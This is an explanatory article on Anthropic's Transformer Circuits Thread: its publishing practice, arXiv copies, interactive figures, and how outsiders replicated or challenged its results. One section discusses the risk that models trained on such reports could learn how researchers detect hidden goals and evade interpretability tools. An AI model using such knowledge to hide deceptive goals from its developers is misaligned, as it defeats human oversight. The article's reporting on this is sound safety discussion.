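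Publishing on its own website has let the team share early work. RSS Parrot lists 54 posts on the Thread between December 2021 and July 2026, 19 of them Circuits Updates. Anthropic said these updates include minor points that the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". In 2018, Distill's editors worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back early results, but they did not change their policy at the time.

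The updates can also be quicker than journal publication, where finding a reviewer alone can take more than a few days. Ameisen mentioned on the Latent Space podcast that colleagues had published a follow-up to one of the case studies in the March 2025 reports. He hadn't worked on it, but he thought the experiment and the diagram had taken them a few days.

### Do these arguments apply to a company?

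Distill's editors were mainly thinking of individual researchers and small collaborations, so only some of their arguments apply to Anthropic, a company that publishes research on its own products.

Publishing on the Thread didn't make the articles any easier to produce, but Anthropic could pay people to produce them. Ameisen said that the team drew each illustration in the two March 2025 reports individually, starting from sketches on a whiteboard. Colleagues with long experience of data visualisation built tools so that the other researchers could make diagrams too, but he still spent a good amount of time aligning arrows. He called the work "a big production", though he thought most papers would need far less because these two were unusually large.

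Paying people also solves the problem of mentoring. When a colleague at Anthropic spends a week improving a diagram, the team can add them to the author list, and nobody has to act as an independent editor and decide whether to reject the article.

The articles seem to help the company recruit, a benefit that Distill's volunteers didn't get. At a team meeting in early 2025, someone asked who had joined at least partly because they found one of these papers so compelling. Ameisen shyly raised his hand, then saw that everyone else had too. They were a biased sample, since all of them had joined the team. Ameisen thought that a plain arXiv paper full of equations would have put off many of the readers the team hoped to attract.

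Self-publication only partly answers the complaint about editors who publish their own work. Readers don't expect a company's website to be impartial, so they aren't misled about who made the decision. But Anthropic itself decides what to publish on the Thread, whereas at Distill another editor could turn an article down, and the journal sometimes brought in an outsider to decide.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what it publishes. It sells Claude and benefits from a reputation for understanding its models better than competitors understand theirs. It could delay or drop a report that damages this reputation without anyone outside knowing. Distill accepted articles from anywhere and no single company's reputation depended on them, although several of the journal's editors worked for technology companies and critics noticed how many of its authors worked for Google.

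A journal wouldn't have fixed this, since reviewers can judge only what authors submit. Outsiders' best evidence is whether the team publishes results that make its own work look less impressive, and it sometimes does. Templeton and colleagues reported that about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead, which leaves about 12 million working features out of 34 million. When Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in an essay a year later that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in the model, he seems to have counted the dead ones, so the technical report gave readers a more accurate picture than his essay did.

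The editors' argument and Anthropic's practice differ most on neutral venues. Most Distill articles had several authors, often from different institutions, and the journal gave them somewhere to publish that belonged to none of them. If they had published on one organisation's blog, readers might have seen the work as mainly that organisation's. The editors thought separate websites could solve this problem, and gave Ha's as an example because each stood alone and wasn't part of any author's or institution's site.

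The Thread hasn't really replaced the open collaboration of the original Circuits project at Distill. It resembles Ha's websites in some ways, since Anthropic's name isn't in its web address and the team said at the start that it might add collaborations with other institutions. But its feed is now described as "Anthropic's Interpretability Research", and even the posts that link to another site mostly link to one of Anthropic's. A Google DeepMind researcher who had done half the work on a joint report could reasonably object to publishing it there.

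Some of this cooperation now happens on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the features and circuits of open models. It announced a collaboration on circuits among several interpretability organisations in August 2025, and new collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF in January 2026. It is a better candidate for a neutral venue than the Thread, although it mainly hosts tools and data.

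### Academic credit and arXiv copies

Authors who publish only on the Thread give up the peer review, DOIs and indexing that Distill provided. A DOI is a permanent identifier that makes a work easier to cite and find, and at least one engineering index covered the journal. Distill also kept each article in a public repository, where readers could see the reviews and how the article had changed, whereas a company can change a page on its own website without leaving a public record.

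This probably matters little to permanent staff at Anthropic, which gives weight to good blog posts even when hiring. It could matter more to a Fellow who later applies for a university job, or to a researcher who wants to return to academia after five years of writing for the Thread.

Other AI researchers do cite the Thread. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2021 framework with a volume, issue and page number, as if it came from a printed journal, and recommends the Thread to readers who want the field's foundational research. That fits the editors' view that people who are open to unusual publications will take good ones seriously anyway. But AI researchers were always the easiest people to convince, and a citation from them doesn't show how a hiring committee in another subject would treat the same work.

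The team has repaired some of the loss by posting copies on arXiv. It first did this in 2022, with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The most recent examples include a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line of text, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe as a combination of counting characters and estimating the space left. At least five reports have copies:

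| Report | On the Thread | On arXiv | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | 8 March 2022 | September 2022 | 6 months |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 14 September 2022 | September 2022 | Under a month |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 21 May 2024 | May 2026 | 2 years |
| *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* | 21 October 2025 | January 2026 | 2–3 months |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness* | 29 October 2025 | January 2026 | 2–3 months |

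Three of the five copies date from the first five months of 2026, and one of them copied a report that was already two years old. The team may have started to care more about having a permanent record, although it hasn't given a reason.

Several of the team's best-known reports don't seem to be on arXiv. Title searches there find nothing for the 2021 framework, the October 2023 report on a one-layer transformer, the two attribution-graph reports of March 2025, or the 2026 papers on natural language autoencoders and the global workspace. Copies could still exist under other titles. It is also unclear whether any of the team's reports has appeared at a conference, which would matter more for academic credit than an arXiv copy because arXiv doesn't peer-review papers.

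An arXiv copy gives a report a date and a stable text on a site that Anthropic doesn't control. It also makes the report easier to find for researchers who search arXiv and have never heard of the Thread. But a PDF can't reproduce the interactive parts. In the PDF of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers have to click on a feature's number to see the larger sample of examples. If those links stopped working, readers of the PDF would lose some of the evidence for the paper's argument.

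The team treats the website version of each report as the main one and the arXiv paper as secondary. Gurnee and colleagues call their PDF an "archival version" and recommend the web version for its better interactivity and styling. In 2018, Distill's editors worried about the reverse, that people would see a Distill article as the "accompanying blog post" for an arXiv paper.

### The risks of publishing, and what Anthropic withholds

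Publishing interpretability research could make it less useful. Future models will probably train on text from the internet, including the team's reports, and could learn how researchers look for hidden goals. A model that deceives its developers might then be harder to detect. The hosts of the Latent Space podcast asked Ameisen whether the team had debated this before publishing the attribution graphs.

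He called it a trade-off and a topic of dinnertime conversation. The same risk applied to other Anthropic papers, such as the one that explained how the blue teams had found the hidden goal. He said Anthropic had so far "erred on the side of" publishing. The team publishes because it thinks interpretability is important and tractable, and it wants more people to work on it. He thought the number of people who took the subject seriously could make a real difference within two years.

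The risk is hard to measure, and it grows as models become more capable. But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding flaws in a method. In 2025 the case for publishing was fairly strong, because the tools were immature and needed a lot of outside work. It would be weaker for a tool that developers relied on to catch a deceptive model, if knowing how the tool worked would help the model evade it.

Some people who worry about AI risk object for a different reason, which is that understanding models better may help companies make them more powerful. Others reply that research rarely improves a model's abilities unless somebody is trying to improve them. Ameisen was more cautious about publishing methods for building capable models than about publishing interpretability research. He said safety research helps people understand models before they become too powerful, while publishing ways to make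 them more powerful does the opposite. He added that decisions about releasing models or training data were for people more senior than him.

Anthropic withholds some details. Templeton and colleagues wrote that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They therefore didn't report the model's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified version of its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

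These omissions limit what a reader can learn. A plot without units can show that an autoencoder improves steadily with more computing power, for example, but a university group couldn't use it to estimate the cost of doing the same. Outsiders who don't know the model's size also can't tell how much harder it would be to apply the method to a model ten times as large. Templeton and colleagues didn't explain which omissions were for safety and which were to protect the company from competitors, though a reader might accept the first reason and resent the second.

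Outsiders also can't access some of the models. For his introspection study, Lindsey used unreleased versions of several Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of the older public versions tended not to take part in the experiments, and the unreleased versions did better. Anthropic has a good safety reason not to release a model that rarely refuses anything, but this means only Anthropic can repeat that part of the study.

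## What does a Transformer Circuits report contain?

A full report on the Transformer Circuits Thread is a long web page that combines a research paper with interactive diagrams. Its text can run to more than 20,000 words. Most of the team's posts are much shorter. About 13 of the 54 posts that RSS Parrot lists are full reports.

### The kinds of post

Readers often have to work out for themselves how finished a post is. On the Thread's front page as of March 2024, the first two research reports are labelled "paper", and the other posts from December 2021 have labels such as "note", "exercises" and "infrastructure". No post after March 2022 has a label, but the titles and one-line descriptions are enough to sort the posts roughly into five kinds.

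A full report presents the evidence from one large study, such as the extraction of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Notes and essays are smaller or more speculative. In October 2024, for example, the team published a "preliminary note" on crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and find features shared by several layers of a model or by different models. Some essays, such as Olah's *Interpretability Dreams*, argue for a way of working.

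The team has also posted tools, such as Garcon and headvis. In its first month it added exercises and "very rough" videos of informal talks. The Circuits Updates form a fourth kind. Two cross-posts link to Anthropic's alignment blog, one about the auditing agents of July 2025 and the other about activation oracles.

| Year | Full reports | Notes, essays and shorter studies | Tools and teaching material | Circuits Updates | Cross-posts | Total |
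|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December only) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| 2026 (to 6 July) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 5 | 19 | 2 | 54 |

The line between full reports and shorter studies is a matter of judgement. Two studies from early 2023 and one on attention from July 2025 could reasonably count as full reports. The 2026 row leaves out at least one later post, the October update about the Jacobian lens.

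At first the team published rarely, with only four posts in 2022, three of them full reports. Circuits Updates began in May 2023 and became almost monthly in 2024, with one for every month from January to September except May, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out. There were none for the last three months of that year. Instead, the team published three preliminary notes as separate posts.

The team posted most often in 2025, including six posts in the 15 days from 24 July to 7 August. It then posted nothing between 19 December 2025 and 2 April 2026, its longest gap in more than two years. Half of its posts from April to early July 2026 were full reports, a higher share than in any year since 2022.

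The updates have also become smaller. The one for April 2024 had nine posts, while nearly every update since August 2025 has covered a single topic. Anthropic called them "monthly updates" in September 2025 but had dropped the word "monthly" by October. It published one more update in November, then none for six months.

### What an update is for

Anthropic starts each update by asking readers to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, rather than those of a mature paper. The wording was the same in the April 2024 and June 2026 updates.

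Updates let the team publish work that would make a poor paper. Chen and Lindsey, for example, never found out why the odd spelling of "bomb" made Claude 3.5 Haiku more likely to refuse. A journal reviewer would probably have wanted an explanation before accepting the work. In an update they could describe how far they got, so that other researchers could avoid spending a month getting stuck at the same point.

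Updates can also discuss open problems and reconsider earlier work. The July 2024 update included a piece on "five hurdles", and a year later Olah revisited the 2021 framework in terms of features. In August 2025 Isaac Kauvar wrote what Anthropic called a "circuit vignette", a short study of how a persona changes Claude's response.

The request appears only at the top of the page, so someone who follows a link to one result, or reads a quotation from it elsewhere, may mistake a few days of experiments for an established finding.

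By August 2024 the updates also named editors. Adly Templeton edited a post that month by Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly about measuring how interpretable features are. Joshua Batson edited the posts for August and September 2025. He and Adam Jermyn edited one of the October 2025 posts together, so Jermyn was still working with the team seven months after *Circuit Tracing*.

Anthropic doesn't explain what these editors do. Harish Kamath edited Anthropic's May 2026 post, which Nicholas Turner co-wrote, and a month later Turner edited one that Kamath co-wrote, so they aren't independent in the way a journal's editors are meant to be. They probably work much like colleagues who read each other's drafts, except that the posts name them.

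### One report in two parts

*Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, two of the team's largest reports, came out on the same day in March 2025. Each has more than 140,000 characters of text, or roughly 23,000 words. Reading both at 250 words a minute would take about three hours, not counting time spent on the diagrams.

| | *Circuit Tracing* | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* |
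|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To explain and test the method | To use it on a commercial model |
| Main model | A small research model with 18 layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Examples | Acronyms, a sports fact, addition | Nine case studies, including rhyme, diagnosis and refusals |
| Limitations | Seven problems, with failed examples | A short account, with links to the longer one |
| Appendices | Computing costs, pruning code, tests of accuracy, notes on the interface, sample graphs | Open questions for each case study, small changes to the method |

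Because of the split, readers can learn how Claude plans a rhyme without first learning how to train the tools. Lindsey and colleagues briefly summarise the method and refer readers to the other paper for the rest.

The introductory example is typical of the case studies. The researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first worked out "Texas" or had memorised the answer.

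The reader first sees a simplified diagram, with arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". Each box is a group of features that the researchers judged to have the same role. The full interactive graph is beside the diagram, and readers can open the features there and decide whether they agree with the grouping.

The diagram is still only a hypothesis. It describes a "replacement model", a version of Claude in which more interpretable parts imitate the MLP layers, and the imitation may not work the way Claude does. The researchers tested the diagram on Claude itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". They had settled the groups of features before running the experiment, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the result. They also found a direct path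 from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The reports describe their limitations in unusual detail. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, describe cases in which their graphs are "essentially useless". In one, the model has to complete "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Induction heads, which the team had understood since 2021, perform this task. But the new method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to it. The researchers concede that this might count as a step backwards.

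Lindsey and colleagues put their most important caveat in the introduction. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies, which they call a biased sample, come from that quarter. A reader who skipped straight to the case study on rhyming could easily think the method usually works. Even for rhymes, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

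In less than five months, the team published posts on some of the limitations. A progress report on attention came out in April 2025, and by the end of July the team had a way to include attention in the graphs. Two shorter studies followed up other problems that Ameisen and colleagues had described. One was about interference weights, which are connections between features that look strong but may never affect what the model does. The other was about replacement models that give the right output by the wrong mechanism.

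The appendices are mainly for people who want to repeat the work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a replacement with two million features for the smallest version they considered of Gemma 2, Google's open model, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. A replacement with five million features, for a model between four and five times as large, would take about 3,844 hours. A university group could use these figures to plan a budget. The researchers also list shortcuts they hadn't tried.

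A statement of who did what follows the main text, with separate headings for the methodology, the infrastructure, the interactive interface, the case studies, the writing and review, and "Support and Leadership". The acknowledgements are broader than most and include the company's recruiters, its facilities staff and Stuart Ritchie of the communications team, as well as people who commented on an early version. The suggested citation lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal.

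Anthropic also published a shorter companion post for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, on its main website. In a blog entry with the same title, Simon Willison recommended the two technical papers to software developers and other readers. He was delighted that they were web pages with linkable sections and interactive diagrams instead of PDFs.

### What readers can do with an interactive figure

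The feature browser in the October 2023 report is the simplest example. The team extracted more than 4,000 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. In the browser, readers can open any of these features and see text that activates it, with colour marking the tokens where it is active. They can also see which tokens the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce next.

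A reader who doubts that a feature responds to Arabic script, as the team says it does, can scroll down to the texts that activate it only weakly. The strongest examples will probably look convincing, because authors choose labels to fit them. If the weak examples include a lot of Hebrew or computer code, the label is too simple. The reader can also pick a random feature that the authors never discuss and see whether it makes sense.

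A PDF could include the weak examples for Arabic script, but the team would have to decide in advance which features to show, because one page per feature would take more than 4,000 pages. The browser lets a sceptical reader choose what to check. The reader still depends on the team's choice of texts, as the misleading "bomb" features later showed.

Attribution graphs almost have to be interactive. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. After the researchers prune it, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to make out on paper. On the web page, readers can click on a node to see what it responds to and what feeds into it. They can also group several nodes and build their own simplified diagram.

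Ameisen and colleagues use the same flexibility to let readers judge their pruning. They link to four versions of one graph, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score measures how much of the important input to the nodes comes from features in the graph, rather than from errors and discarded nodes. Going from 236 nodes to 55 makes the graph much easier to read but lowers the score by 0.17. A reader who thinks that is too large a drop can open the larger graph and look for what the smaller one leaves out.

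The researchers also provide a random sample of graphs and 50 randomly chosen features from each of their two models, so that readers don't see only hand-picked examples. Few readers will open many of these, but the team can't know which ones a critic will check, so it has reason to be careful with all of them.

### The work behind a page

Anthropic hasn't published how many hours it spends on a report. The most direct evidence is the contribution statement, where building the interface was a large enough job to have its own heading. Ameisen remembers aligning arrows by hand, which suggests that the illustrations also took a good deal of time.

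Much of the work on a diagram is interpretation. The researchers sometimes started from model-written labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They therefore grouped features by hand, which they describe as labour-intensive.

Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. If only a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, nine successes would take about 36 attempts, or 36 to 72 hours of tracing if failures take as long as successes. The true figure must be higher, because a case study usually involves several prompts and the experiments to check each result can take longer than the tracing.

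The team regards the interface as research, too. Lindsey and colleagues count it among their most important contributions, because they found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" without it. I find this persuasive, because a graph is of little use to a researcher who can't find the Texas features among its hundreds of nodes.

Some of this effort carries over from one report to the next. The displays of example texts in *Circuit Tracing* are similar to those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and the team released a simplified version of the graph interface for others to reuse, without some of the analysis tools that its researchers use to explore a graph quickly. However, the team has to produce the drawings and the hand-made groups from scratch for each report.

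### Very long pages and how people read them

A page of 23,000 words is hard to finish in one sitting, and its most useful parts may be far apart. In *Circuit Tracing*, the full discussion of missing attention comes after the method, three worked examples and a long set of evaluations. The paper advises readers who want the broader findings to skip the evaluations.

The interactive parts have drawbacks. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the graph interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn, but they made it optional by describing all the key results in the text and simplified diagrams. Selecting a group of nodes requires a mouse and a keyboard, so it is awkward on a phone, and anything that appears only when the reader points at it will be missing from a printout.

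Many people start with something shorter than the report, such as the companion post or a blogger's summary, while others prefer to watch someone use the tools. Neuronpedia's announcement of the public graph tool links to a video by Latent Space, and Neuronpedia also offers a notebook for people who would rather learn by running code. Johnny Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (August 2025) pointed readers to a video tutorial and to an overview of the research by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Neuronpedia also turned its newsletters into a podcast with NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for summarising documents, but has since dropped the series.

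The most useful aid may be the chance to try the method. The graphs in the March 2025 papers cover only prompts that the team chose. Two months later, Anthropic released software for making new graphs, which a group led by its Fellows had built with Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosted a browser version, where anyone could type in a sentence and get a graph. By August, according to Lin, users could also strengthen or suppress features to see the effect, and view long prompts more easily. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, 2025) describes the underlying library and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

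These public versions now appear soon after the team's reports. The global workspace paper appeared on 6 July 2026, and on 10 July Neuronpedia announced a tool for the paper's Jacobian lens on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. In October the site introduced an improved lens and announced a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

But all of this works only on models whose weights are public. A reader can give Gemma the sentence about Dallas, change the city and see how the graph changes, but for Claude can see only the graphs that Anthropic decided to publish.

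## How are the results checked without formal peer review?

Anthropic's interpretability team relies on colleagues and outside researchers to check its results. Some of the outside researchers repeat the team's experiments and sign published comments on them. Other people test the methods on open models after a report comes out. These checks have worked well for toy models and fairly well for general methods. They are much weaker for claims about Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on it.

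### Before a report comes out

*Circuit Tracing* credits people for internal review, but Anthropic hasn't said what they have to check or whether any of them can stop a report from being published.

The team sends some drafts to researchers elsewhere. For example, in 2022 Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI repeated many of the experiments in the draft of *Toy Models of Superposition*, using code they wrote from the draft's description. That is a better test than running Anthropic's code, because their own code wouldn't inherit its bugs and they would soon notice if the description left something out.

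The experiments were small enough for this to be practical. The toy model takes a list of features, *x*, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds the weights, b is a list of adjustments, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If there are more features than numbers to store them in, the model has to ignore some features or let them overlap.

McGrath worked out the case of two features and one number exactly, and found a solution the team had missed. The team knew that the model could give the features opposite directions, with one making the number positive and the other making it negative. McGrath showed that it can also give both features nearly the same weight, about 1/√2. If both features are present at strength 1, the model then rebuilds them perfectly (ignoring the bias b). If only one is present, the model rebuilds both at strength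 ½, because either feature alone produces nearly the same number. This solution works best when both features are important and often appear together. The team replied that it hadn't realised this could happen unless the features were correlated.

### Comments published with a report

McGrath's analysis appears at the end of the report under his name, with the team's reply. The team borrowed this practice from the original Circuits project and from Distill's experiment with discussion articles. The page has ten comments, six of which describe replications of at least some of the results. Two of the report's authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, wrote one comment, and another has an Anthropic co-author, so not all the comments are independent.

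Some commenters explained results that had puzzled the team. For example, the team had measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The team measured how much of a dimension each feature takes up. Two features at right angles take up a whole dimension each, two in opposite directions take up half a dimension each, and five arranged as a pentagon take up two fifths each. The team noticed that these shares add up to the number of dimensions when the features are well packed, but it had only observed this in experiments. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that the shares are then roughly the same as leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row contributes to a table of numbers. Leverage scores always add up to the number of independent dimensions.

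Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported an early test of sparse autoencoders in their comment. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, and an autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Anthropic's team later made autoencoders its main method.

Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, described a test that could have gone against the team's assumption that models represent features as directions. Other researchers had trained a transformer on random legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a non-linear probe, a small network that can combine activations in complicated ways, but not with a simple linear probe. This seemed to contradict the assumption. Olah suggested that the model might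 be using directions for a different set of features. Nanda then found that the model recorded each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" rather than as black or white, and a linear probe for those features worked. Because Olah made his suggestion before anyone knew the answer, the result is much better evidence for the assumption than an explanation made up afterwards would be.

However, the team chose the commenters from people it had already discussed its preliminary results with. None of them argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several meanings. Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger, who wrote one of the comments with an Anthropic researcher, later joined the company. The field was so small that independent experts would have been hard to find, but the team could have invited a sceptic.

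The most awkward replication accompanied the next report, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained similar toy models on limited data. Each model had 10,000 features and as few as two numbers to store them in. With a small dataset the models memorised individual examples, and with a large one they learned features that also applied to new examples. Between those sizes, adding data temporarily made the models worse on new examples, an effect known as double descent.

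Jermyn, still an independent researcher at the time, found the same three stages, but at quite different points:

| | Original report | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Middle stage begins | About 700 examples | About 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Error on new data in the middle stage | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

He ran his models several times and couldn't find the cause. The team thought some setting must differ between the two versions but couldn't tell which one. The team wasn't very concerned, because it cared whether the transition existed, not where it fell.

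That is a reasonable answer about the dataset sizes, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, also found double descent after changing the number of features and several other settings. But an error thousands of times larger should be explained, even in a toy model, and a strict journal editor might have insisted on that before publication. Readers of an ordinary paper, however, would probably never have heard about the discrepancy, whereas here they can see both sets of results on the same page.

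Jermyn also tested two explanations for when the models start to learn general features. Under the first, a stronger penalty on large weights should have made this happen with less data, but it made no difference. The second was that the models need to see each feature several times in different combinations. His results fitted this better, as the change came after each feature had appeared about ten times. He warned that this explanation was probably incomplete.

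### Comments on the 2026 reports

The team still invites outside comments on at least some of its reports. Anthropic invited specialists in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment on its July 2026 paper on the global workspace. Their responses are in a separate document, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. It is unclear whether the team did the same for its earlier 2026 reports on emotion concepts and natural language autoencoders.

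Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the paper. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey in May and June, while the team was still working on the paper, which changed partly because of these exchanges. They marked the passages of their commentary that discuss findings made after they wrote its first draft.

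One of their questions was about "ignition". In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter consciousness either fully or not at all. Their first draft noted that the team hadn't shown anything similar in Claude. In later experiments, the team gave the model ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the workspace quickly settled on one possibility.

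They also found the workspace's estimated capacity of about 25 concepts surprisingly large, since human working memory usually holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were different words for parts of the same idea. There were only about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer.

This is what good peer review is supposed to achieve, and it took only weeks. But Dehaene and Naccache, who called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, had an obvious interest in it because it supports their own theory.

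The second group was less convinced. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote their response with two colleagues. They admired the research but considered the case for a global workspace inconclusive. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects specialised modules that otherwise work separately. Anthropic's team had no evidence that the rest of Claude is divided into such modules, so the four researchers questioned what it means to say that the workspace "broadcasts" to them.

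Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third response. He tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and replicated the core claims. He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, though he had expected this before reading the paper. He was less sure of the detailed claims about its structure, some of which might not hold for other models. He offered no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

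Nanda also looked for simpler explanations of the results. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The team's explanation is that it first works out "France" and then "Paris". The model might instead combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without taking two separate steps. In that case, replacing "France" inside the model should change the answer about as well as replacing "Paris" does.

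In Claude, replacing the intermediate step worked considerably better in the relevant layers, so Nanda thought the simpler explanation unlikely. But in Qwen, the two replacements worked about equally well for some of the prompts he examined. His replication therefore supports the general claim more strongly than the claim that the two-step explanation holds in every case.

Others have since used the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the paper, reproduces a small example on an open model. The article concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

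### Independent tests

Commenters invited to read a report before publication may feel some obligation to the people who asked them, while researchers who test a method afterwards choose their own questions.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested attribution graphs on a task that other researchers had already explained. The graphs depend on a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model.

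Goodfire gave the model the unfinished sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a year after 1711. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire could therefore compare its results with a mechanism found by a different method.

The researchers drew a graph for the 1711 sentence and picked out the features with the greatest influence on the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and measured which answers each feature promoted.

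The transcoder found features related to larger numbers, with much less work than the original study needed, but they didn't match the known mechanism very closely. The most influential feature for the answer "18" strongly promoted years after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a general comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The researchers also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones and responds to phrases such as "pros and cons".

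Goodfire considered this a successful replication because the method found relevant, interpretable features in a model that Anthropic hadn't chosen. That is a fair conclusion about the features. The graph is less encouraging, because it would give a reader a messier explanation than the one researchers already had. Goodfire selected its features from a single sentence and hand-picked the clearest ones to describe. It thought combining many sentences might produce a cleaner result.

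By 27 October 2024, outside researchers had posted an open-source replication of that month's crosscoder note. They trained a crosscoder to compare two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model, one from before its training as a chatbot and one from after, and reproduced the note's core results. They released the crosscoder and their code so that others could check both for mistakes. The note was preliminary, but it contained enough detail for others to use.

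A more serious challenge came in February 2026. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers argued that the method behind attribution graphs tends to leave out steps in a computation. They built a tiny network with a known mechanism, which computes:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

"a XOR b" is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the network.

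The transcoder gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but it never used a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the network solves the problem in one step instead of two. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, they could see both steps.

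They traced the problem to the penalty for using many features. A feature that already writes to one layer can write to others with little added penalty. In the version Anthropic used, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything the feature writes. If it writes a vector of length one to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9, or 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The transcoder can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by doing as much as possible with early features.

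The researchers found signs of the same problem in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. With separate transcoders, the numbers were similar across layers. When the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the model's answer seemed to come from the first two layers.

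The researchers also studied how Gemma completes the standard MIT software licence, which includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", both in the MIT licence and in one they had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features. Its graph made the model appear to have memorised the text, while the separate transcoders' graph suggested general grammar with a little memorisation.

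The toy network is convincing evidence that the problem can occur, but it doesn't show how often it occurs in a model like Claude, where a lookup table for every combination of inputs would be impossibly large. Nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence, so the cross-layer version could be correct, as the researchers acknowledged.

Readers also questioned the work in public. One argued that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs outside the original 16. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still be different, but they liked the suggested test. Another reader had already tried something close to the researchers' preferred solution, a separate penalty for each layer, and had seen little improvement.

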